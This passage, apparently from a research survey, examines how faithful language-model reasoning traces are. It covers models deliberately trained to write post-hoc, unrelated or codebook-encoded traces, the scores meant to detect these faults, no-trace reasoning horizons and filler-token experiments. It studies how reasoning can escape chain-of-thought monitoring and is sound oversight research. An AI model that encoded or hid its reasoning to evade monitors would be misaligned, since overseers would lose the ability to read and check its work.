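The researchers needed models with known faults to check whether the scores detect the right ones. They made these models from OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, and used three tasks: counting the swaps needed to make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, working out dates and business days, and finding the largest connected area of 1s in a grid. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, got 15–18% right on these tasks without a trace and 92.5–100% with one, so a trace should matter on them.

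Training used 5,000 examples per task for each fault. For the post-hoc fault, the prompt included the correct answer and a request for plausible reasoning to support it. For the internalised fault, the correct answer followed a trace about a different task, such as date calculations for a question about binary strings. For the encoded fault, a codebook replaced numbers and important words, so in the grid task 1 became "minnow", 2 became "salmon", and an island became a "reef". A control model was trained on 5,000 ordinary traces per task.

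Liu and colleagues calculated the scores before training and at four points during it. Each fault showed up mainly in the score designed for it. As training went on, the post-hoc model diverged further from the baseline on Necessity, and the internalised model diverged further on Substantivity. The encoded model differed from the baseline on Paraphrasability, but the difference was clearest early in training and later shrank, most visibly in the grid task. A developer who tested only the finished model could therefore miss encoding that had been easier to detect earlier. Some scores did not follow the expected pattern, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to the difficulty of training the encoded and internalised models without losing accuracy.

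These results are averages over many questions and are less informative about a single trace. When Liu and colleagues varied the paraphrasing method, the encoded model's average Paraphrasability ranged from −0.020 to −0.048, with standard deviations of 0.043 to 0.059. The average had the expected negative sign each time, but the effect was smaller than the spread of the scores.

A more serious weakness is that Liu and colleagues left the correct answer in the prompt when they removed the post-hoc model's trace to calculate Necessity. The model could copy the answer, so a low score was almost guaranteed. The test therefore shows that Necessity falls when the answer is available elsewhere, but not that the score would detect a model that had worked out the answer internally, which is the case that matters most in practice.

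The other two faults were also unusually obvious. Anyone reading a trace about reefs and minnows, or about calendars when the question concerns binary strings, would notice the problem. A fault that developed on its own might affect only part of a trace, or leave it looking normal. A model could also have several faults at once. The experiment shows that the scores respond to the faults they were designed for, but it can't show how often they would miss subtler versions.

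The baseline is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues treat the original model as healthy because nobody can confirm that any model's reasoning is healthy. If the original already wrote some of its traces after settling on an answer, a comparison with it would understate the problem.

### Telling a model not to think

The two prompts used to measure necessity differ in more than the trace, because the second also contains an instruction not to reason, which may itself affect the answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained intensively on one format may do badly when the format changes, which would inflate its scores. The fall from 0.95 to 0.10 would then reflect both the loss of the trace and the unfamiliar prompt.

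The test can also understate how much a model needs its trace, because a model told not to reason first may still reason in its answer or in text the experimenter can't see. Researchers who test commercial models therefore check how many reasoning tokens the provider reports, and limit the visible answer to a word or a number where they can.

Removing the trace in several ways helps with the first problem. Lanham and colleagues, for example, left the trace empty and asked for the answer immediately, without telling the model not to think. If an instruction, an empty trace and a single set of dots all leave the probability of 75 near 0.10, the wording of one prompt is unlikely to be the cause. If the results differ widely, the experimenter has learned more about the prompts than about the trace.

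### Which models need a trace, and for what

Even a clean result applies only to the model and kind of task tested. Lanham and colleagues found that, on seven of their eight question sets, writing a trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, answers changed less often as models got larger and as the sums got easier. A changed answer isn't always a better one, and some of the smaller model's changes may have been noise, but we would expect this pattern if stronger models can solve more of a problem before they write anything.

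Since then, the range of tasks that models can do without a trace has grown considerably. One way to describe it is a time horizon, meaning the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (September 2026) estimates this for answers without a trace by fitting a falling curve to the model's success rates. In simplified form, the curve is

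p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

On 31 sets of questions with very short answers, the fitted curve put Astra's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, at 2.5 hours. But Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, and there were too few long tasks to show where it would begin to fail. As a result, the curve was so flat that it put 80% success at one minute. To compensate, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimated horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. The earlier GPT-5.5 had an estimated horizon of 3 minutes, though also with a very wide interval.

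A commenter objected that nothing in the data shows Astra would score zero on longer tasks, and that it might well succeed on 60% of tasks lasting two to four hours. The commenter would say only that Astra's horizon, if it has a meaningful one, is probably above 8 minutes. The objection is fair because the result depends heavily on the invented data. Using three invented sets instead of ten raises the median estimate from 21 to 39 minutes.

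The figures for individual tasks are more useful for deciding whether a trace is needed. Astra's horizon without a trace was about 24 minutes on competition math, but 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle similar to sudoku. Astra also got 97% right on a set of school math problems much like the baker's, compared with 84% for GPT-5.5. So if Astra wrote S1 to S6, it probably wouldn't need them, while a trace for a KenKen puzzle might be essential.

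The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested models on math without written working. Its report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), warns that several properties that make AI systems easier to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty and cover only math, where Astra does particularly well.

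The time a person would take is a poor guide to some other tasks. In the informal comparison of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol described in the first section, one question asked for a physicist whose first name begins like a cereal. To identify the cereal, the model had to get from a description of Japan's flag to Japan, then to sake, then to rice. When answering directly, Astra was right every time and Sol was right 5% of the time. But Astra was right only 20% of the time on the chain that began with Einstein's birthplace. Someone who knew all the facts could follow that chain in a minute or two, much less time than they would need for the math problems Astra can solve. The number of facts the model has to find one after another seems to matter more here than the time a person would take.

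Part of the improvement comes from better prediction of ordinary text. A base model is a language model before the later training that turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model. Its perplexity measures how badly it predicts a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token))

A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that lower perplexity in the base model and some changes to the architecture improve reasoning without a trace. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2026), draganover collected evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better reasoning without a trace. Models with lower perplexity may also differ in other ways, such as size and training data,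 so the correlation alone doesn't establish the cause.

Developers work to lower perplexity because it generally makes models more capable. If the relationship holds, models will need a trace for fewer and fewer tasks as this work continues. A Necessity score from one model therefore can't be applied to its successor, even if both write the same sentences about the baker's rolls.

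## When extra tokens help although their words do not matter

Removing a trace removes both its words and its token positions. To find out which a model needs, researchers give it text whose meaning can't help. They have done this in three ways, and people often cite the results as if they all showed the same thing.

| Experiment | What it would look like for the baker's problem | What a good score shows |
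|---|---|---|
| Filler at answer time | An existing model reads the question and 50 dots, then answers | That model can use the extra positions |
| Training with filler | A model learns from examples with dots in place of S1 to S6 | Training can produce a model that uses the positions |
| Training on the wrong traces | A model learns from examples in which a trace about a fishmonger stands between the baker's question and the answer 75 | Training can produce right answers without sensible traces |

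None of these experiments tests whether a model that normally writes S1 to S6 uses what those sentences state.

### Teaching a small network to use dots

Early commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with dots than without them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether the transformer architecture was the reason. They trained small networks on 3SUM, a puzzle where the network must decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Each digit position is added separately, and only the last digit of each sum is kept. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three numbers add up to 00, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

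This puzzle splits into independent parts, so one dot's position can add 05 and 75 while another adds 22 and 13. In the solution Pfau and colleagues describe, each dot's position adds one pair in one layer and searches in the next layer for a third number that brings the sum to 00. The answer position then only has to check whether any of them found one. A list of n numbers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 12 numbers need 66 dots, one per pair.

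A four-layer network solved lists of six numbers with or without dots. On lists of 12, it scored 100% with dots and 66% without, which is close to guessing. The version without dots had trained for five times as long. When Pfau and colleagues froze most of a trained network and gave it only 60% of the original number of dots, it still scored 98%. That fits the explanation, because the original number was about twice the number of pairs.

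The network learned this only because half of its training examples included the pair sums. Networks that trained on dots alone did no better than networks without dots. Training on examples in which each step depended on the one before didn't help either. Eight of nine networks trained this way did not benefit from dots, and the ninth hardly needed them. Steps in ordinary written reasoning often depend on earlier ones, so Pfau and colleagues thought existing language models were unlikely to benefit from filler, but they didn't rule it out for later models.

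Other researchers train models on special tokens. *SPOT* (2026) replaces stretches of reasoning with a pause token and trains the token's hidden state to match the stretch it replaced. In the baker's trace, a pause token could replace S2, and its hidden state would have to carry whatever later passes need from S2. A second stage trains the model to handle pauses that someone else inserts in different patterns.

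*Thinking Without Words* (2026) has a model reason in reserved tokens that have no ordinary meaning. These tokens are encoded reasoning if it matters which of them the model picks, and filler if it doesn't.

Training doesn't always teach a model to benefit from filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that reinforcement learning gave a large Qwen3 model strong preferences among kinds of filler, but neither reinforcement learning nor training on examples produced a benefit that lasted when the researchers tested the model.

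### Why dots can't replace serial working

Extra positions let the model do more computation in parallel, but they do not add sequential steps. A result can return to the first layer only through the token the model writes, and here that token is always a dot. Dots can therefore help with 66 independent sums, but not with a chain of 66 sums in which each depends on the previous result, unless the model has enough layers to compute the whole chain.

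Complexity theory makes this precise with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at every input length n, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of n. These may include gates that output the majority value of their inputs. A transformer without a trace can solve only problems in this class. Adding nᵏ dots lengthens the input to n + nᵏ, but the number of gates still grows no faster than some power of n, and the depth stays the same. Pfau and colleagues conclude that a transformer with dots can still solve only problems in TC⁰.

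They left open whether dots let a transformer solve every problem in the class. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that dots do, for a slightly idealised transformer. Their construction writes the problem as a logical formula and assigns a separate position to each possible combination of values for its variables. 3SUM has three variables, one for each number in the sum, so a list of 12 would need 12³ = 1,728 positions. The method with 66 dots needs far fewer because it uses attention to search for the third number.

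Some problems are probably outside TC⁰, such as deciding whether a route connects two points in a network, or combining a long string of moves, as in the puzzle that He and colleagues used. If standard conjectures hold, no fixed-depth transformer can use dots to solve these problems at every input length n if the number of dots grows no faster than a power of n. A transformer can solve them if it writes out intermediate results. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) likewise describes pause tokens as adding "wider" parallel computation that is strictly less powerful than a chain of thought.

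Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a network with dots can solve the route problem if it gains depth by repeating a block of layers more times as the input gets longer. The number of repeats need only grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Repeating the block a fixed number of times, such as twice, leaves the network within TC⁰.

Like the theorems about written traces, these results don't determine whether dots help a particular trained model with a particular short problem.

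### Existing models that gain from filler

By late 2025, some commercial models had learned to use filler without special training. Greenblatt (2025) tested this in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* with 907 fairly easy competition problems. One problem is to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The model saw ten solved examples and had to reply immediately with a number. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, placed in the prompt between the problem and the answer.

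Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, got 45% of the problems right with nothing added. It got 51% right with the counting, with 300 words of dummy Latin, or with the problem stated five times, and 50% with dots. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, because Greenblatt compared the same problems with and without the added text.

The gain from filler is still small next to the gain from a real trace. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of these problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, so filler produced about an eighth of that gain. Longer filler didn't close the gap. Counting to 1,000 gave 51.5% and counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%.

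The effect also varies a lot between models. The table shows Greenblatt's results on arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations.

| Model | Nothing added | Counting to 100 | Problem stated 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
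| Qwen3-235B | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |

Counting seriously worsened Gemini 3 Pro's performance, although repetition helped it more than it helped Opus 4.5. Greenblatt warns that filler might help only with arithmetic. The competition problems also involve a lot of arithmetic, so a model could score higher on them just by calculating better.

Repetition differs from filler in that the added words are relevant, even though they contain nothing new. A plausible reason it works better for some models is that each position in these networks can draw only on what comes before it, so the model processes "A baker fills 7 trays" before it reaches the question. In the second copy, every position can draw on the whole problem. Merrill and Sabharwal use a similar device in one of their proofs, where blocks of extra positions make up for the fact that the original ones can't draw on later positions.

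Pfau and colleagues had also built a task in which rereading helps. The network had to count pairs of numbers that add up to zero, but the numbers were encoded, and the key came only at the end. A small network scored 94% when the numbers were repeated after the key as filler, and 79% when it had to answer straight away.

### Reading intermediate results at the dots

A higher score shows that the extra positions helped, but not what the model computed at them. *Reading Between the Dots* examined the internals of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on tasks with a known intermediate result.

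| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact and a sum | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not tested |
| Two facts and a sum | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, added | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A fact and a letter | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | The value of one variable, given others | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

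Kimi K2 was tested on slightly easier equations. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well on the Mozart task, but scrambled numbers or letters gave a score about 10 points lower. Filler placed before the question didn't help. The gain grew with the length of the filler, then levelled off and eventually shrank. On the Mozart task, DeepSeek V3 already scored about 72% with 100 to 500 filler items.

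To find out what the dots held, the researchers used a technique called the logit lens. A network normally turns only its last hidden state into scores for possible next tokens. The logit lens applies the same conversion to hidden states in earlier layers, which gives a rough list of the words or numbers each state is closest to. The procedure has four steps:

1. Save the hidden states at every dot.
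2. Apply the logit lens to those in the second half of the network, and subtract the average over all questions, so that tokens that score highly everywhere drop out.
3. Add up the remaining scores over all layers and dots, and keep the top 50 tokens.
4. Give the list to another language model, without the question, and ask which values the first model was working with.

One such list included the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "Np" and 93, which point to the elements boron and neptunium. The intermediate results were among the top two candidates in 35–85% of cases before the second model received the list, and in 82–94% with the better of two judges. These figures cover only questions the model had answered correctly.

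Some of the judge's success came from its own inference. For sums of two atomic numbers in DeepSeek V3, it found both numbers 82% of the time, but only 36% of the time when the researchers left only numbers in the list, so it had evidently been using element names as clues. It was almost never right when given the list from a different question, so it wasn't just guessing from what such questions usually involve.

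With ten dots, the first atomic number appeared mainly at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

Researchers may be able to read a result at a dot even if the model doesn't use it to answer. To test whether the model does, they ran it on two questions with the same number to add but a different fact, and transplanted the stored keys and values at the dots from the first run into the second. The answer to the first question typically ranked 96th among the possible next tokens in the second run before the transplant and 11th afterwards, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. For sums of two atomic numbers, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was readable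 had 93% of the effect of transplanting all 53, and the other 41 had little effect.

That is good evidence that the model used what it had computed at the dots. The low rate of complete swaps suggests that it also got information in other ways, for example directly from the question. The tasks also suited the logit lens, because each intermediate result was a number or a name. The lens might miss a plan, or anything else that doesn't correspond to a word.

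### Gains that don't come from working on the question

Filler can raise or lower a score for other reasons. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* tested 17 kinds of filler and found that a Qwen3 model's accuracy at multiplication depended heavily on the kind. Several of the kinds that lowered accuracy most when the prompt had no solved examples raised it most when the prompt had ten. Another Qwen model got 90.6% of the multiplications right without filler but almost none after lists of animals, fruits or colours, because it wrote long outputs instead of short answers. The lists changed the format of its replies, so the low scores are weak evidence about its ability to multiply.

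The researchers also blocked the filler positions from drawing on the question, and the gain remained in multiplication without solved examples. Those positions had no access to the numbers, so nothing at them could have been a step in the calculation. The filler may instead have changed how the model spread its attention, or moved the answer to a more favourable position.

This is consistent with the results from DeepSeek V3, where filler helped only when it came after the question. But it means that a gain from dots isn't enough to show hidden working. The transplants provide the missing evidence for the tasks in *Reading Between the Dots*, but nobody can repeat them on Opus 4.5 without access to its internal states.

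### Training on traces from other problems

Unlike dots, swapped traces look like reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The traces recorded the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to try and always explores the one that seems to lie on the shortest route. A program can replay such a trace and detect any illegal step.

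Valmeekam and colleagues trained three networks on 500,000 examples each. One learned from correct traces, another from traces that belonged to other mazes, and the third from solutions alone. They repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a language model already trained on ordinary text, using 50,000 examples with traces in plain sentences. The table gives the share of correct paths for mazes like those in training and for an unfamiliar kind with long corridors.

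| Training data | New network, familiar mazes | New network, corridor mazes | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, corridor mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

The new networks did as well with swapped traces as with correct ones, and far better than with none. Networks trained on open, cave-like mazes did better on such mazes with swapped traces (89.1%) than with correct ones (56.2%). Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%.

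Valmeekam and colleagues regard the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with this. But swapped traces gave the model no advantage over training on solutions alone, while correct traces raised its score on corridor mazes by 21 points. They note that the model may have seen maze problems before, which would explain its high scores without traces.

It is unclear why swapped traces helped the new networks so much. They may have worked as filler, or they may have taught the networks something about grids and legal moves that applies to every maze. Training on strings of dots as long as the traces would help tell these explanations apart. A maze is also an unusual test because the answer is a long series of moves, so a network can do some step-by-step work while writing it.

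*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) removed that complication by using school math problems whose answer is a single number. A program generates the problems, so it can check every line of a trace against the quantities that step should use. The networks were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on problems with up to 15 operations. A network that always answers zero would score about 15%.

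| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

A network that never wrote a trace scored 87.6% (last row), higher than the 81.7% for swapped traces. Both averages are high because many of the problems were short enough to solve directly. On problems with exactly 15 operations, the score was 98.8% with valid traces and roughly 20–25% without them.

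The scrambled traces are harder to interpret. Puduppully and colleagues put the words and numbers of the opening sentences in random order and left the rest intact. The network learned to write traces in that form, and none of them passed the check, but with 10% scrambled it was as accurate as the network with valid traces. A trace can therefore help without being a valid derivation, but the network may still have used the text's content, since most of it was in order and even the scrambled part contained the right numbers.

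### How often right answers come with valid traces

A network can also write invalid traces even after training only on valid ones. In the school math experiment, this was rare on familiar problems. Of the correct answers to problems with 15 operations, 0.5% had an invalid trace. The figure rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23.

An invalid trace can still contain the numbers that lead to the answer. Of the 750 invalid traces behind correct answers at 23 operations, 352 failed because the program couldn't parse them. In another 234, a step used the wrong quantity but still got the right number. For example, if the baker also had 84 paper bags and S3 subtracted the 9 from those, the reasoning would be wrong but the result would still be 75. In another 119, a wrong number didn't affect the answer because the network later multiplied it by zero.

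The full counts at 23 operations also show how closely valid traces and right answers go together.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 1,626 | 109 |
| Invalid trace | 750 | 1,611 |

The answer was right after 94% of valid traces and 32% of invalid ones, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee a valid trace, as Puduppully and colleagues emphasise. A valid trace was still a strong sign of a correct answer, even on the hardest problems.

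The maze networks show a similar pattern. In familiar mazes, 97.7% of correct paths came with a valid trace. In a smaller experiment with longer searches than any in training, the share fell to 51.8%. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final path, the network trained on correct traces from cave-like mazes improved in accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its successful traces that were valid fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

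A valid trace with no unnecessary steps doesn't show that the network worked out which steps the question needed, because the trace may just follow the form of the solutions used in training. Networks trained on the shortest possible solutions wrote no unnecessary steps in 99.9% of traces on 15-operation problems, compared with 40% for networks trained on solutions that calculated every quantity in the problem.

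### Whether this makes the words meaningless

Kambhampati and colleagues cite the maze results in their case against calling traces thoughts, though they claim only that traces need not have a meaning people can interpret. The results don't support the stronger claim that models make no use of the content of their traces. Swapping traces in the training data removes any link between a trace and its answer, so the network can't learn to get the answer from the trace. Valid traces keep that link, and a network that uses it will predict the answers better. The two networks end up with different weights, so how one uses its trace is poor evidence of how the other does.

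In the school math experiments, Puduppully and colleagues trained one network on swapped traces with the same number of operations as the valid ones, so it had roughly as much text to work with. It scored 19.2% at 15 operations, compared with 98.8% for the network trained on valid traces. Extra positions can't explain that gap, so the content of the valid traces must have helped, through training, at answer time or both.

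A more direct test is to swap the trace of a trained model for another text, as Liu and colleagues do to compute their Substantivity score. If a model trained on traces like S1 to S6 still answers 75 after a trace about a fishmonger, it didn't need the content of its own trace for that problem. It may still use the 84 when S2 is present, and the experimenter can find this out only by keeping the trace and changing that number.

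## Testing single steps: altering, deleting and resampling them

If an experimenter changes the 84 in S2 and the model still answers 75, the result is hard to interpret. The model may not have used S2, or it may have taken the 84 from S3, which repeats it.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two ways a step can contribute to an answer. In their example, a model has to find the distance between the centres of the inscribed and circumscribed circles of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15. In the "and" case, one step computes the radii, R = 65/8 and r = 4, and the next puts them into Euler's formula, d² = R(R − 2r). The answer, √65/8, depends on both steps, so damaging either should change it. In the "or" case, the trace gets √65/8 from Euler's formula and again from coordinates. Damaging one calculation may change nothing, because the other still supplies the answer. An experimenter who alters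 one step at a time would then conclude that neither matters.

Researchers test single steps in four main ways, which also differ in what the model does after the change.

| Test | What the experimenter does to S2 | What the model does next |
|---|---|---|
| Altering | Changes its numbers | Answers at once |
| Deleting | Leaves it out | Reads the other sentences and answers |
| Resampling | Has the model write another sentence in its place | Continues the trace to its end, then answers |
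| Erasing from the weights | Trains the model until it is unlikely to write S2 | Answers without a trace |

### The True Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues designed a score that covers both the "and" and the "or" case. Let s be the step under test, C the steps before it, and y\* the answer the model gives after its full trace. The experimenter makes damaged versions, s′ and C′, by adding a small random number between −3 and 3 to each number in the text. If the step under test contains no numbers, the experimenter deletes it instead. The model then gives a forced answer under each of the four combinations, which yields two differences:

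Necessity: N = P(y\* | C, s) − P(y\* | C, s′)

Sufficiency: U = P(y\* | C′, s) − P(y\* | C′, s′)

Each difference works like a drug trial, which compares patients with and without a treatment under the same conditions. N is large when the answer needs the step even though the earlier steps are intact, as in the "and" case. U is large when the intact step can restore the answer although the earlier steps are damaged, which reveals the "or" case. The True Thinking Score is the average of their sizes:

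TTS(s) = ½ (|N| + |U|)

Because the score uses absolute values, a step also counts as used if it pushes the model away from its answer. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a step that scores near 0 is probably decorative.

The table applies the score to two steps of the baker's trace, with invented probabilities of the answer 75.

| | S3: "84 − 9 = 75" | S5: "75 + 9 = 84, which is 7 × 12" |
|---|---|---|
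| Earlier steps intact, step intact | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Earlier steps intact, step damaged | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Necessity | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Earlier steps damaged, step intact | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Earlier steps damaged, step damaged | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| True Thinking Score | 0.59 | about 0.21 |

When the model reaches S5, it already has 75 from S3, so damaging S5 lowers the probability of 75 by only 0.01. Judged by a necessity test alone, S5 would seem decorative. But when the numbers in S2 and S3 are damaged, S5 raises the probability of 75 from 0.05 to 0.45, so the model can evidently use the check when it has to.

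Averaging necessity and sufficiency makes high scores rare. A step that is perfectly necessary but not at all sufficient, or the reverse, scores 0.5. To score above 0.7, a step needs more than 0.4 on both. S3 contributes a lot in both ways but scores only 0.59. The share of steps above 0.7 is therefore much smaller than the share that matter.

The score also misses a step's effects on later text, because the model answers immediately after the step under test. S1 contains no number, but it may lead the model to subtract the 9 in S3 instead of adding it. Deleting S1 and forcing an answer gives the model no chance to write a different S3.

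### Scores on competition problems

Zhao and colleagues tested three small reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on math problems and common-sense questions. The best-known figures come from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME, a difficult American school math competition, where steps averaged a score of about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. Later steps scored higher on average.

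Some self-checks had almost no effect. About 12% of the Qwen model's checking steps scored below 0.005, as did 21% of those from Nemotron, the smallest model. In one case, the model calculated the side of an octagon as 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then wrote that it would compute this more accurately, used √2 to eight decimal places, and got 4.14 again. Each step of this check scored below 0.005.

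The scores on AIME were distributed much like those on easier problems. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that harder problems make models rely more on their traces, but experiments by Jia and Mu support that idea. The two findings may be compatible. Harder problems usually lead to longer traces, so the share of important steps can stay low even if their number rises. An average over steps also can't show whether the model would fail without the whole trace.

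### Making a model use a step or ignore it

Zhao and colleagues also looked inside the network for a sign that a model is using a step. In each layer, they averaged the hidden states of steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored zero. If the difference reflects use of a step, adding it to a step's hidden states should make the model rely on that step more, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect.

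They tried this on damaged steps. The engagement test used cases where the model had given the right answer despite a damaged step. They added the difference to see whether the answer became wrong. The disengagement test used cases where a damaged step had misled the model. They subtracted the difference to see whether the right answer returned. The table shows how often the answer changed on AIME, using a difference calculated from another competition. The control is a random vector of the same length, and each figure comes from the layer where the method worked best.

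| Model | Engagement: random | Engagement: calculated | Disengagement: random | Disengagement: calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (7 billion) | 1.5% | 55.5% | 21.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama (8 billion) | 2.5% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 47.1% |
| Nemotron (1.5 billion) | 6.5% | 39.0% | 76.5% | 91.2% |

The engagement results are more convincing, because random changes of the same size rarely had an effect. In the disengagement test, random changes restored the right answer for Nemotron in more than three-quarters of cases, so almost any disturbance seems to weaken the damaged step's influence. But the engagement test counts any wrong answer, and a stricter version would count only the one that follows from the damaged number.

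The most useful case is a trace with damaged early steps and a correct self-check that the model doesn't use. Adding the difference to the check restored the right answer in up to 51% of these cases, so the check often contained enough information to correct the answer.

The sufficiency term was also worth including. When Zhao and colleagues chose the important steps by necessity alone, the resulting difference changed 10.0% of answers in one test and 41.6% in the other. Using the full score raised these figures to 38.0% and 62.5%.

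### A replication with larger models

*True-Thinking Score (TTS)*, a page in Thinking Machines' documentation for its Tinker service, reports a replication on 50 competition-style problems with three newer models.

| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per problem | 31.7 | 27.1 | 11.3 |
| Average score | 0.054 | 0.086 | 0.144 |
| Steps at 0.7 or above | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
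| Steps at 0.3 or above | 5.7% | 11.1% | 19.1% |
| Steps at 0.005 or below | 59.3% | 55.1% | 35.1% |
| Self-checks at 0.005 or below | 56.5% | 54.7% | 36.3% |
| Problems solved | 58% | 60% | 70% |

High scores are again rare, which supports the original finding. Thinking Machines also concludes that larger models write fewer decorative steps, but the number of steps could explain much of that difference. Multiplying the steps per problem by the share at 0.7 or above gives about 0.6 high-scoring steps per problem for the smallest model, 0.8 for the middle one and 0.6 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The largest model therefore has about as many high-scoring steps per problem as the smallest, but it either writes fewer other steps or writes longer steps.

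The share of decorative self-checks is well above the 12–21% that Zhao and colleagues found. Thinking Machines attributes the difference to how it splits the text into steps. It cuts at words such as "Wait" and "So", which can separate "Wait, let me re-check" from the calculation that follows.

Another difference probably inflates the share of steps classed as decorative. Zhao and colleagues track the answer the model gives, while the replication tracks the correct answer. When a model is heading for a wrong answer, the probability of the correct one may stay near zero, so the steps that led to the wrong answer would score near zero even though they determined it. Thinking Machines reports near-zero scores on the 30–42% of problems that the models got wrong, and interprets them as a sign that the model never found a workable solution.

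### Deleting one sentence at a time

The True Thinking Score requires the probabilities of possible answers, which many companies don't release. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a test that needs only the model's replies. They asked 16 models to think step by step, split each response into sentences, deleted one sentence, and had the model answer from the question and the remaining sentences. The necessity rate is the share of deletions that changed the answer. They also gave the model the question with just one sentence, and called the sentence sufficient if the model gave its original answer.

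The six tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, sorting news by topic, and answering school math, school science, medical and common-sense questions. The table shows some results for two of them.

| Model | Reviews: necessary | Reviews: sufficient | Math: necessary | Math: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
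| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Grok-4 (reasoning) | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion) | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty combine the two rates as necessity × (1 − sufficiency), so sufficiency lowers their score, whereas it raises Zhao and colleagues' True Thinking Score. The scores differ because Zhao and colleagues subtract what the model would answer with the step damaged, while Basu and Chakraborty subtract nothing. If GPT-5.4 can judge a review by reading it, it will answer correctly whichever sentence accompanies the review. A sufficiency of 98.2% therefore shows that the task is easy for the model, but it is weak evidence about the sentence.

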